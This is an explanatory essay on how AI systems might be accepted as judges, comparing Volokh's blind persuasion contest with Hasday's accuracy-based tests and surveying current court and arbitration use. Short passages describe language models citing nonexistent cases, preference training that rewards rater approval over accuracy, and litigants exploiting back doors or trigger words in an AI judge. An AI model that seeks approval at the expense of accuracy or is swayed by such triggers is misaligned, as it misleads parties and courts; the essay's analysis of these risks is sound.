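# The persuasive-opinion standard for accepting AI judges

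## What judicial opinions do and what an AI judge would be

An AI judge is an artificial intelligence system that decides legal disputes in place of a human judge. Lawyers disagree about what such a system would have to demonstrate before a court could rely on it. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued for the persuasive-opinion standard, under which a legal system should accept an AI as a judge once its written opinions regularly win blind contests against those of human judges. Other writers would look at whether the rulings are correct, and some would not accept an AI judge whatever the evidence. To choose among these positions, a reader needs to know what an opinion is for and which legal questions have answers that anyone can check, and it helps to know roughly how current AI systems learn to write.

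### What an opinion contains and who reads it

A judicial opinion is a judge's written explanation of a decision. Most opinions set out the facts, state the law, apply the law to the facts and announce a result. In an imaginary case, a tenant sues for the return of an $1,800 deposit. The judge finds that the tenant moved out on 1 June and that the landlord sent her nothing until 20 July. The judge then states the law, which is a statute requiring a landlord who wants to keep any of a deposit to send the tenant a written list of damage within 30 days. Because 49 days passed, the landlord has lost his right to the money, and the judge orders him to pay the tenant $1,800.

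The order alone would end the dispute. Juries in common-law countries return verdicts without reasons, and many routine orders run to a line or two. Judges write reasons because several groups need them. The landlord, who lost, wants to know whether the judge understood his argument, and his lawyer needs something specific to attack on appeal. When several judges hear a case together, they read a colleague's draft to decide whether to sign it or dissent. An appeal court needs the findings of fact kept separate from the legal steps because it reviews them differently. American appeal courts mostly leave a trial judge's findings alone unless they are clearly wrong, but they decide questions of law afresh. The public needs the reasons too, including lawyers who will advise other landlords. In common-law systems, a higher court's reasoning binds the courts below it, so an opinion can govern people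 who had no part in the case.

These readers want different things. An opinion may satisfy an appeal court and still leave the losing party convinced that nobody listened. This matters for any contest between human and AI opinions, because the contest needs a panel of evaluators to read the opinions and report whether they persuade. An expert evaluator is much more like the appeal judge than the landlord.

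### Finding facts, applying law, developing law

Small changes to the deposit case give the judge quite different work. Suppose the landlord swears he posted the list on 15 June and the tenant swears it never came. The judge now has to find a fact by deciding whom to believe, based on testimony, a postmark, perhaps a neighbour's recollection. If both sides agree that the list went out on 20 July, the judge only has to apply settled law. Now suppose the landlord sent the list on time but by text message, the statute dates from 1974 and requires a notice "in writing, delivered to the tenant", and no court has decided whether a text message counts. The judge has to develop the law by choosing a reading and giving reasons for it that will hold up in later cases.

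Someone who reads only the opinion can check the count of days herself and weigh the argument about text messages, since the whole argument is on the page. She cannot check whether the landlord lied, because the opinion describes the testimony only as its author understood it. An opinion that gets the testimony wrong can still be entirely convincing to someone who never heard the witnesses.

### Easy cases, hard cases and ground truth

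Here, a case is easy if competent lawyers would agree on the outcome and hard if they would disagree. Hard cases therefore have no agreed right answer to test an AI judge against. New legal questions are usually hard, but old law can also produce hard cases when it depends on a word like "reasonable" and the facts are borderline.

Testers can check a ruling against ground truth, an answer known independently of the evaluators' opinion, only in easy cases. In those cases, they can write "landlord pays $1,800" on the answer sheet before any judge, human or artificial, has seen the file. They can then check the ruling for legal correctness, which is agreement with what the law requires where the law settles the matter. Nobody can write such an answer for the text message case, and asking ten law professors would provide only their opinions.

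A later ruling by the highest court does not really solve this problem. The ruling binds everyone because of the court's position, and if one vote had gone the other way, the opposite answer would bind everyone. It makes the question easy for the next tenant, but it doesn't prove that an earlier judge who read the statute differently was wrong. Some legal philosophers, most prominently Ronald Dworkin, held that even hard cases have right answers. Even if they were correct, that helps a tester little, because no one can produce the answer in a form that the other side has to accept.

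Even hard cases contain parts that anyone can check, such as whether a precedent exists, whether a quotation is accurate, and whether the statute was in force at the time. An opinion that gets these wrong is defective on any theory of law. Disputed facts also have a true answer (the landlord either posted the list or did not), but courts often cannot discover it. So a tester who wants to grade fact-finding would need cases where the truth came out some other way.

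### How language models learn to write

The systems that people now propose as AI judges are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on a very large body of it. In the basic stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including judicial opinions. To produce an opinion, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text so far and repeats the step. This procedure does not include looking up the law, although commercial legal tools connect a model to a database of cases. It is therefore unsurprising when a model fluently cites a case that does not exist, and AI errors have already appeared in court orders.

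A model at this stage is good at continuing text and poor at doing what a user asks. Developers correct that partly through preference training, which adjusts the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and equal scores mean even odds. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Because the scores measure approval, accuracy affects them only to the extent that raters notice or care about it.

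Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, as in much of mathematics and software. Easy legal cases could provide some of these problems, but no program can check the result in a hard case, so training on hard cases has to rely on imitating past opinions or on somebody's approval.

A blind comparison also measures approval. An organiser gives the same case file to a human judge and an AI, removes names and other marks of origin from their opinions, puts both into the same format and gives them to evaluators in random order. The evaluators report which opinion persuaded them, meaning that they agree the result is legally right and do not merely admire the argument. Blinding prevents prejudice for or against machines from affecting the results, provided that the evaluators cannot guess the author from the style. It does not remove the effect of chance.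 Over 20 comparisons, an AI exactly as persuasive as its human opponents would still win eight or fewer about one time in four, so a short contest is weak evidence either way.

### Drafting and deciding

Most of what courts now do with AI falls well short of an AI judge. Volokh builds up to the AI judge from the role of the judicial staff attorney, a lawyer who works for the court and prepares opinions. He first considers an AI that writes the opinion as the judge instructs, then one that proposes the result, and finally one that decides the case.

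The familiar use of AI in judging is to write what the judge tells it to. Sir Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes his defence that he took full personal responsibility and already "knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 American judges, several of whom said they treat the software like a judicial intern and give it only questions whose general answer they know. Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Illinois, has set out her own limits in a standing order. She uses AI to research, edit and look for weaknesses in her holdings, but she told the National Law Review in *Illinois Judge's Standing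 Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* that she does not let it establish facts or decide how the law applies to them.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, has gone further and lets an AI propose the result. Its "AI Arbitrator" handles construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, and only if both sides opt in. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process. The parties upload their submissions and evidence, the system summarises the case, and the parties correct the summary. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and confirms the structure for the legal analysis. The system, which was trained on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, then writes that analysis and a proposed award. The human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, revises them if necessary and issues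 the final award.

Formally, a human arbitrator decides each case, but an arbitrator who approves every AI draft adds little beyond a signature. How much the human contributes depends on how often arbitrators depart from the draft, and the American Arbitration Association gave no figure for this in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

Courts have begun to face this problem. A justice of the peace in Oristano, Sardinia, left part of a chatbot's reply to him in a judgment, including its offer to compose a paragraph in judicial style. The losing company appealed. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Sędzia wkleił dialog z AI do wyroku. Zaskakujący finał apelacji* that the appeal court in Cagliari upheld the ruling because the pasted text did not prove that the judge had let the chatbot interpret the law, assess the evidence or make the final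 decision. The company has since taken the case to Italy's supreme court. A Canadian decision, by contrast, set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the difficulty of detecting such overreliance when the text contains no invented cases.

An AI decides a case when it chooses the outcome and that outcome binds the parties without a human first reconsidering it. The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, meets only the first condition, because it gives one party a simulated decision that binds nobody. So far, the full examples are hypothetical. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new republic in which human legislators write the laws and a state language model named "Judge.AI" applies them to the facts. In *AI Can Assist Human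 Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat says he would have taken his own traffic ticket to a "judge-bot". He suggests a more modest pilot scheme for minor cases in which the parties consent and keep a right of appeal to a human judge. The AI would still be deciding these cases, since its ruling would stand unless someone appealed.

As of October 2026, the main institutions that have set rules stop short of this. In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the judiciary of England and Wales committed to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", and a judge there must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Its pilots have covered tasks such as transcription, redaction, summaries and chronologies, according to Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach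 to AI use* (2026). An official task force issued interim guidance for the US federal courts in July 2025 that cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Arbitration allows AI the largest role, but even there the AAA considers its tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, though it plans to extend the tool beyond construction this year, as Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026)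 reports.

Some senior judges expect the line to move. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted in April 2026 that dedicated programmes will "decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges" (Local Government Lawyer, 2026, *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”*). By August he was warning an audience in Sydney against autonomous machine decisions without the parties' fully informed consent (Sinha, 2026, *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia*). Parties will find it hard to give that consent unless someone can tell them how reliable the machine is and how its reliability was established. What evidence should be enough to let an AI decide a case?

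## Volokh's case for accepting AI judges whose opinions persuade

Volokh would look for that evidence in blind contests between opinions, but he never claimed that anyone could build a program that could win them. When he posted the draft introduction on his blog, he described the article as "more futurism than law as such" and allowed that an AI might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. He argues that if a program can write briefs (lawyers' written arguments to courts) well enough to compete with human lawyers, turning it into a good judge is not much harder.

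That condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2019. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe an experiment that the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky published in July 2025. He gave Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had recently argued before the US Supreme Court, then asked it the justices' questions. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin thought many of the answers sounded plausible, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question. The experiment covers only one oral argument, judged by one lawyer, whereas Volokh's condition concerns written briefs judged by evaluators who do not know who wrote them.

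### Results rather than process

Volokh starts from the principle that people should judge an AI by its output and ignore its method. In his example, a system that diagnoses patients reliably enough is intelligent enough to be a diagnostician, and patients should use it whether or not they call it intelligent. He takes the idea from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 that if people cannot tell a computer's conversation from a human's, they can reasonably say that the computer thinks. Similarly, if a system reliably produces opinions that readers regard as sound, Volokh sees no reason to require a particular method. He gives a similar answer to critics who say that a machine cannot follow rules, be sincere or feel compassion.

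Volokh would require an AI judge to give reasons, not just announce who had won. Human judges often issue one-line decisions, and the public accepts this because it trusts the judge's character or oath, or because courts are too busy to explain everything. An AI has no character or oath to trust, so Volokh expects AI judges to write more opinions than human judges do.

### The contest

Volokh's "Modified John Henry Test" compares a machine with ordinary performers. It is named after the railway worker in the American folk story who hammered holes for explosives by hand, beat a steam drill in a race, and died of the effort. Volokh thinks the race made the wrong comparison, because the railway could not hire a whole crew of John Henrys and only needed a drill that did better than its average crew. The persuasion test is the same test applied to judges, with persuasion as the measure.

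He illustrates the general test with ten performers, ten tasks and ten expert evaluators. For judges, it might run like this:

1. The organisers pick ten cases and give the same files to ten human judges and the AI.
2. Each of the eleven writes an opinion in every case, which makes 110 opinions.
3. The organisers remove anything that identifies the author.
4. Ten evaluators read the opinions and report, for each one, whether it persuaded them.
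5. The organisers compare the AI's record with the average human record.

If every evaluator reads everything, the AI receives 100 verdicts and the human judges receive 1,000 between them. If 620 of those 1,000 are favourable, the average human judge has persuaded an evaluator 62 times out of 100. The AI then passes with 62 or more, even if the best of the ten humans scored 80. Volokh leaves the exact decision rule open. The legal system could require a majority of the panel to find the AI good enough or, to be more cautious, a larger share.

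Volokh is also imprecise about what the evaluators report. In his version for lawyers, they say which brief persuades them most, but for judges he mostly talks about how often the opinions persuade. The two measures can give different results. An AI whose opinions were always solid but never the best of the eleven could persuade evaluators as often as the average human judge without ever ranking first. Measuring how often opinions persuade fits his argument better, because an evaluator may rank an opinion first and still think the wrong side won.

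Ten cases would be too few for a decision as important as whether to accept AI judges. The AI could lose ten of the 100 verdicts because of a single bad opinion, since ten evaluators reading the same text are likely to notice the same weakness. A serious contest would need many more cases, which would make it more expensive. Volokh accepts that such tests are expensive, but he notes in discussing briefs that one test can serve many clients.

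Volokh calls comparing AI judges with average human judges the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". Self-driving cars only have to match ordinary drivers to be useful, he argues, and ordinary drivers are not that good. The comparison group depends on the court. He would compare an AI candidate for the Supreme Court with the experienced appellate judges who would otherwise get the job, and a candidate for a state trial court with ordinary trial judges. An AI that only matched these judges would still be worth having, in his view, because it would be cheaper and faster and so would open the courts to people who cannot afford them now. He also expects software to keep improving while the human average stays about the same.

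An average can hide how bad the worst mistakes are. Volokh recognizes this problem with courtroom interpreters and suggests weighting their errors by seriousness, because turning "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more damage than several small slips. A count of persuaded evaluators has no such weighting. An AI loses one verdict whether an evaluator disagrees with its debatable reading of a statute or sees that it ignored the statute altogether.

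### Why persuasion and not correctness

Persuasion is the obvious measure of a lawyer's work, because clients pay for briefs that persuade. Volokh argues that judges write to persuade too. Justice Elena Kagan, who represented the federal government before the Supreme Court and then joined it, described the change as going from persuading nine justices to persuading eight. Some trial judges in Pennsylvania end their opinions by telling the appeal court that it should affirm their order, much as a lawyer would. These examples show that persuasion is part of a judge's job, but Volokh needs a separate argument about correctness to show that the more persuasive judge is the better one.

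Volokh argues that nobody can score correctness without first settling what it is. Observers disagree about which rulings are fair, wise or correct, and the same observer may find several answers defensible. Legal realists, who doubt that legal rules alone determine many decisions, would question whether a single right answer exists. Testing for persuasion avoids this dispute because each evaluator applies her own idea of correctness. If an opinion persuades her, she has concluded that its result is legally correct and accepted any discretionary choices in it, such as the length of a criminal sentence. Volokh points out that ordinary litigation already works this way, since the side that persuades the judge wins even when no one can prove that the judge was right.

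An opinion can persuade ten experts and still be wrong. Volokh does not quite claim otherwise, and he concedes that evaluators have biases and fall for fallacies. His defence is that people have to choose judges somehow, and without a truly objective measure, the best they can do is pick evaluators they trust and see which judges persuade those evaluators. This is a good defence in a hard case like the one about the text message, but a much weaker one in an easy case, where testers know the correct answer.

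### Being persuaded and praising an opinion

Lawyers often call an argument persuasive when they don't accept it. A law professor may believe that a text message is not a notice "delivered to the tenant" and still give high marks to an opinion holding that it is. Volokh would count her as unpersuaded because she doesn't accept the opinion's conclusion. In a hard case, a reader can admire well-made opinions on both sides but can accept only one side's conclusion, so praise would not show which side she thinks should win. If a judge keeps persuading evaluators that its conclusions are right, Volokh thinks it makes little sense for them to call it bad at judging.

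Volokh explains in a footnote that by persuading he means getting the evaluator to agree, however easy that was, so an opinion can count as persuasive without changing anyone's mind. For example, an evaluator who already favoured the tenant counts as persuaded by an opinion for the tenant. This makes the score harder to interpret, because an AI could do well by choosing results that most evaluators already like and defending them competently. Organisers could find out how much the writing contributed by asking evaluators for their view of each case before they read the opinions.

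Volokh also addresses the worry that persuasion can be manipulative, which he calls "persuasion anxiety". He quotes Cicero's warning that eloquence without wisdom usually does great harm, and he mentions the heroine of Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, whose family talks her into rejecting the man she loves. He replies first that the evaluators would be people such as retired judges, who have spent decades listening to trained persuaders and are probably good at discarding improper appeals to emotion. Second, if such a panel is persuaded, its members have accepted the reasoning, which in his view is all anyone can reasonably ask of an opinion.

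The second reply does not help much, because people who have been manipulated have also accepted the reasoning. Volokh's case therefore depends almost entirely on how well experienced judges resist manipulation. He thinks retired judges probably resist it well, but he cites no measurement. He also had human persuaders in mind, since those are the ones the judges had experience with.

### How the AI would choose a result

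Unlike a lawyer writing a brief, a judge has to choose which side to support. Volokh suggests that at first a human judge could ask the AI for a separate opinion supporting each possible outcome, read them all and adopt the one that persuaded him. Later, the program could make the comparison itself. Volokh presumes that software able to write persuasive briefs could also predict, with considerable though imperfect accuracy, which of several briefs would persuade. He thinks this scoring component is all an AI judge needs beyond what an AI brief-writer already has.

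He puts the design into symbols. R is the set of possible results in a case. For any result r, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion in its favour. For any opinion o, P(o) is how persuasive that opinion is to a particular group of evaluators. The program chooses

a ∈ R such that no b ∈ R has P(M(b)) > P(M(a))

and issues the opinion M(a). In words, it writes the best opinion it can for every result and picks the result whose opinion scores highest. Volokh gives the formula for an AI staff attorney that recommends results to a human judge, and he later describes the AI judge's task in the same terms.

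The text message case has two possible results, so R = {tenant wins, landlord wins}. The program drafts M(tenant wins), which argues that the legislators of 1974 wanted tenants to have a paper they could keep, and M(landlord wins), which argues that a text message is writing and that it reached her. If the scoring component predicts that the first opinion would persuade 58% of evaluators and the second 47%, the program issues the first opinion and the tenant gets her $1,800. The figures can total more than 100% because each opinion is read separately, and some evaluators would agree with whichever one they saw. If the scores were equal, both results would satisfy the formula, and the designers would need another rule to break the tie.

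Either component of such a program can fail. The scoring component might overrate the landlord's opinion at 61%, so the landlord wins with an opinion that would persuade fewer evaluators than the rejected one. Or the drafting component might miss the best argument for the tenant and produce an opinion that persuades only 40%. The landlord then wins with 47%, even though the scores were accurate. Volokh's formula assumes that M(r) is the best opinion available for each result, but a real program can only supply the best one it found. The persuasion test would catch some of these failures, because human evaluators read the opinions the program issues. But they would not see the rejected drafts, so they could not tell which component was at fault.

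### From drafter to decision-maker

Volokh expects companies tired of large legal bills to fund AI brief-writers, which courts could then cheaply adapt to draft opinions for human judges. In the last step, which he calls the "AI Promotion", the program moves from advising judges to deciding cases. He compares this to a law firm making an associate a partner. Before the promotion, a partner checks each of the associate's drafts. Afterwards, the firm relies on its overall judgment that the associate is good enough to work without those checks.

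Volokh sets two conditions for the AI's promotion. Human judges must have found that they almost never need to revise or second-guess its drafts, and its opinions must pass the persuasion test. The first condition is reliable only if the judges read the drafts carefully, since judges who sign whatever they receive will also report that the drafts rarely need revising. The same problem arises with arbitrators who approve AI awards. For briefs, Volokh proposes a better check, in which a blind panel compares the AI's unedited briefs with AI briefs that a human lawyer has edited. If the panel cannot find a difference, the editing may not be worth paying for. A court could test opinions the same way before dropping human review.

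Volokh thinks keeping a human judge in charge carries its own risk, because a judge with the last word can reintroduce his own prejudices about race, sex or class, or favour a lawyer who is a friend or gave money to his election campaign. An AI can pick up prejudices too. If 95% of black defendants and 75% of white ones were convicted in the criminal cases it was trained on, it may learn that pattern. Volokh would screen the training data and have the program ignore attributes such as race, though he admits that it might still pick up on correlated features like accent. He would then run the same case twice, changing only the witness's demographic details, and compare the results. Testers can't reliably do that with a human judge, who would remember the first version. As elsewhere, he asks only that the AI be at least as fair as human judges.

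The promotion would not have to be permanent. Volokh suggests rerunning the contest every three years or so with whatever new programs are available, because software keeps improving. He sees little reason to give an AI judge life tenure, since it has no career to protect.

### Facts and predictions

Volokh would test fact-finding by accuracy rather than persuasion. He would give an AI and several experienced human judges recordings of live testimony, along with documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses would be lying, some telling the truth and some mistaken. The organisers would know the truth in each case, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later or because they had held some evidence back. The AI would pass if it found the truth at least as often as the humans did. Apart from this test, it might still have to explain its findings so that the public would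 believe them.

Volokh admits that cases with a known answer are not typical, since in many real disputes the truth never comes out. He asks why anyone should trust the AI less than humans in those disputes if it did as well as they did in the test. One possible reason is that the AI's accuracy might fall faster than theirs as the evidence gets thinner, and the test might not reveal this.

Predictions are harder for Volokh's argument to handle. A court that develops the law often has to guess how people will respond to a new rule. For example, if text messages count as notice, landlords might start sending them to numbers they know are out of date. The contest can only measure which predictions the evaluators believe, and Volokh concedes that their foresight "won't be that reliable". An AI could therefore win because the evaluators share its mistakes. He still considers the contest the best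 measure available, since human judges are poor at foresight too. Courts could check some predictions years later, but by then the rule would have governed many cases.

Volokh is willing to keep humans in charge of the most divisive questions, such as abortion or gun rights. He imagines a "Highest Constitutional Council" of people, perhaps chosen more for their wisdom than their legal skill, who could review the AI Supreme Court's decisions. He guesses that the AI Chief Justice would still do about 90% of the human one's job. He may have been more cautious in a lecture at Stanford in late 2018, where, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, he said that human judges may need to step in when a case calls for developing the law. That exception would cover the text message case as well as abortion, whereas in the article he sees little reason to prefer human judges for most questions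 of legal development.

### Hacking and glitch exploiting

Volokh would accept an AI that wins the contest only if it is also secure. Outsiders might break in and change its code, a designer might leave a back door and sell access to it, or the company that built the program might bias it in favour of its own lawsuits. Volokh separates hacking from what he calls "glitch exploiting", where nobody alters the program. For example, if certain words in a brief happened to go with winning in the cases the program learned from, a litigant who discovered this could put those words in every brief.

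Human judges have similar weaknesses. Litigants bribe or threaten them, or hire lawyers they like, and Volokh cites an account of Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s in which half the judges of a huge court system were open to bribery or pressure. But he thinks the danger may be greater with AI, partly because a single program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, while a bribe buys only one judge. People also know roughly what mistakes human judges make and expect most of those mistakes to have modest effects. No one believes that magic words will make a human judge rule for whoever uses them, but it is at least conceivable that they could work on an AI.

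Volokh's remedies are tentative. Inspectors could audit the code, as casino regulators do with slot machines, but humans may not be able to read the decision structures that machine learning produces. The government could let anyone run the program, so that an advocacy group could test it for racial bias, but a rich litigant could then run thousands of versions of its own case to find one that wins. A jurisdiction could also keep several independently designed programs. Volokh suggests this mainly for deciding facts by vote, but it would also leave a spare if one design proved vulnerable. He expects military and security agencies to find general solutions because they will face the same problem, though he says one can never be sure.

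The persuasion test would not reveal most of these problems, because its evaluators read opinions from a limited set of cases in which no litigant is looking for a weakness. An AI designed to write the best opinion for any result could also write a convincing one for the result a hacker wanted, at least in a hard case. Security therefore has to be a separate condition, as it is in Volokh's statement of the standard.

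### Why arbitration would come first

Volokh believes that AI judges in the United States would generally need a constitutional amendment. The federal Constitution requires judges to take an oath and provides for their salaries, which suggests to him that the framers had human beings in mind. Some federal judgeships that exist only by statute might be exceptions. He thinks requiring an amendment is good, because a change this large should have much more than bare majority support. He expects that support to come only after long experience with AI in lesser roles.

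Arbitration can provide some of this experience, because the parties choose it by contract. Volokh expects businesses to accept AI arbitrators early, since many care more about saving time and money than about having a human hear their case. The first uses might be in narrow disputes, such as those over which documents one side must give the other before trial. His prediction has partly come true. The American Arbitration Association has an AI that drafts awards, although a human arbitrator still issues them. The University of Chicago's *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* reports that the law professor Eric Posner, in an April 2026 lecture, raised the possibility that AI will spread in private adjudication before it does in the courts. He doubted that it would replace human judges any time soon.

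Consumers have more reason to be wary, because many people suspect arbitrators of favouring the companies that keep hiring them. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree in advance on a set of test cases and on the correct result, or range of results, for each. If the AI arbitrator reaches those results, or others that both groups find acceptable, both endorse it. He admits that the groups may not be able to agree on any answers. If they can, they can grade the AI against those answers without asking whether its opinions persuade anyone.

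## The case for testing AI judges on correct results instead

Some writers would test every AI judge, not just consumer arbitrators, against answers fixed in advance, or as close to that as possible, regardless of whether anyone found its opinions convincing. The law professor Michael Hasday makes the most detailed attempt to explain how in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (2025). He argues that if a legal system could show that an AI judge was more accurate than a human one, most other objections to it would lose their force. People would have little need to know how a program reached its results if they knew those results were right. He cites a study that found people rate AI judges as less fair mainly because they expect them to be less accurate and thorough, and to a lesser extent because they miss a human's understanding.

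An accuracy test measures only whether the result is correct, so an AI could pass it with one-line orders that gave the losing party no reasons. A court that wanted reasons would have to require them separately.

Hasday rejects persuasion as a measure because an opinion can persuade and still be wrong. He imagines a park that bans vehicles and a father who pushes a baby stroller through it. A reader who is sure the father did nothing wrong reads a clever opinion against him and now thinks the case is close, though she still sides with him. A one-line ruling in his favour doesn't change her mind about anything. Hasday counts the first opinion as more persuasive, even though she thinks it is wrong. Volokh would count the second as more persuasive, because by persuasion he means only that the reader agrees with the result, so the example doesn't count against his test. An opinion that won agreement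 for a wrong result would count against it, but to find one, a tester needs a way to identify wrong results that doesn't depend on the readers.

### Cases with settled answers

The simplest way to test whether AI judges reach correct results is to give easy cases to AI and human judges and count how many each gets right. Hasday uses baseball to work out what such a count could prove. The "robot umpire", a tracking system that calls balls and strikes, is the only artificial judge that nearly everyone accepts as more accurate than people. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong.

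Out of 100 cases, let A be the number with a settled answer and B the number without one. Let C be the share of the settled cases that human judges get wrong, and D the share that the AI gets wrong. Hasday argues that a consensus can form that the AI is more accurate if

A × (C − D) > B

The left side is the number of mistakes the AI avoids in settled cases. The right side is the most it could lose in the unsettled ones, if it does worse than the humans in every one. In his example, 95 pitches in 100 have a settled answer, and umpires get 8% of those wrong while the machine gets none wrong. The left side is 7.6 and the right side is 5, so even someone who distrusts the machine on every borderline pitch should prefer it.

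Courts rarely resemble baseball in this way. Suppose 60 cases in 100 have settled answers and the AI makes no mistakes in them. Human judges would have to get more than two-thirds of those easy cases wrong before the AI could pass the formula. Hasday expects litigated cases to be harder than average, because lawyers choose which disputes to bring. He thinks asylum cases, foreclosures and patent applications may come closer to baseball, since lawyers do not select them in the same way. An AI that fails the formula may still be the better judge, but its record on easy cases alone can't show that it is.

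Where a law aims at some result, testers can also check whether it happened, and bail is the usual example. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2018 study Hasday quotes, estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Critics reply that the data record a missed hearing as flight even if the defendant had a sick child, and that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. Others say that bail decisions should also reduce racial disparities, which this test doesn't measure. Hasday concludes that very few areas of law would suit this method. Tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) has no single agreed purpose, and nobody can measure how well contract law achieves its purpose.

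### Agreement with higher courts

Hasday proposes counting how often higher courts agree with a judge. Courts would assign cases at random to human and AI judges of the same rank and compare how often the court above reversed each group. He would limit this to decisions on a written record, such as whether to dismiss a claim before trial, because an appeal court cannot check an impression of a witness it never saw. Courts could also compare how often the losing side appealed.

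The US Supreme Court reviews only about 0.1% of federal appeals court decisions, and those cases are unusual, so Hasday would have higher courts review a random sample. He would leave out cases where the higher court overruled its own precedent, since the lower judge was right to follow the precedent.

Hasday illustrates the scheme with the US immigration system, though he does not advocate adopting it there. When he wrote, the 23 members of the Board of Immigration Appeals handled nearly 30,000 appeals a year, or about five each per working day. In 2005, one federal appeals court reported reversing the board at least partly in 40% of cases over the previous year. His scheme would promote some board members to a new reviewing court and give their old seats to AI judges. The new court would then review a random set of decisions by human and AI judges. He believes the Attorney General could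 make this change without new legislation.

The proposal would give courts a number they could collect from real cases, but that number measures how well a judge anticipates the court above. If the reviewing judges misread a statute, an AI that reproduced their misreading would get a perfect score. Hasday accepts this because a judicial hierarchy already treats the higher court's answer as correct. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark about the Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". This is a reasonable definition of accuracy for a lower court that has to follow its superiors, but it doesn't help with the highest court, which no other court can reverse.

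Persuasive writing can still affect this measure, too. Reviewing judges usually read the lower court's opinion, so a convincing one may lead them to uphold a wrong result. It may also discourage the loser from appealing. The immigration example mostly avoids this problem, but only because board members generally decide appeals without a written decision.

### Agreement among judges

A tester could instead treat the majority view of qualified judges as correct. Hasday bases this on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each judge independently has the same chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%.

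An AI built on this principle would predict how every judge in a district would rule on, say, a motion to dismiss, and then issue the majority's decision. Hasday thinks it could fairly be called more accurate than whichever single judge the parties would otherwise have drawn.

Even counting the majority is difficult, because different methods can give opposite results. In Hasday's example, the program predicts that Judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, while Judge C is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's likelier vote gives a two-to-one majority for granting it. But if the court assigned one of the three at random, the chance of a denial would be five in nine. Hasday prefers the second method in theory, though he worries that it gives predictable judges too much influence.

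The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If a shared mistake makes each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. Hasday argues that judges must do better than chance, because otherwise a coin could replace them. That is plausible for most cases, but most judges could still share an error on particular questions. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, which is the point in dispute in a hard case.

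Whether an AI model appears to outperform judges can depend on the benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, used the judges' average sentence as its standard, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study infers that such a model is closer to "any plausible ground truth", but this does not follow. Suppose five judges give sentences of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 months, and a model gives 38. The model is 8 months from the average of 30, while the judges are 12 months from it on average. But if the correct sentence was 10 months, the model is off by 28 months and the judges by only 20 on average. Closeness to the average does show consistency, which has value in sentencing because similar offenders should get similar terms.

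### Following the law more closely than judges do

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A judge who applied the law strictly would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

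GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, whereas sympathy influenced the human judges and precedent did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, without success. The 31 judges were split among four versions of one case, with only about eight per version, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often judges in general depart from precedent.

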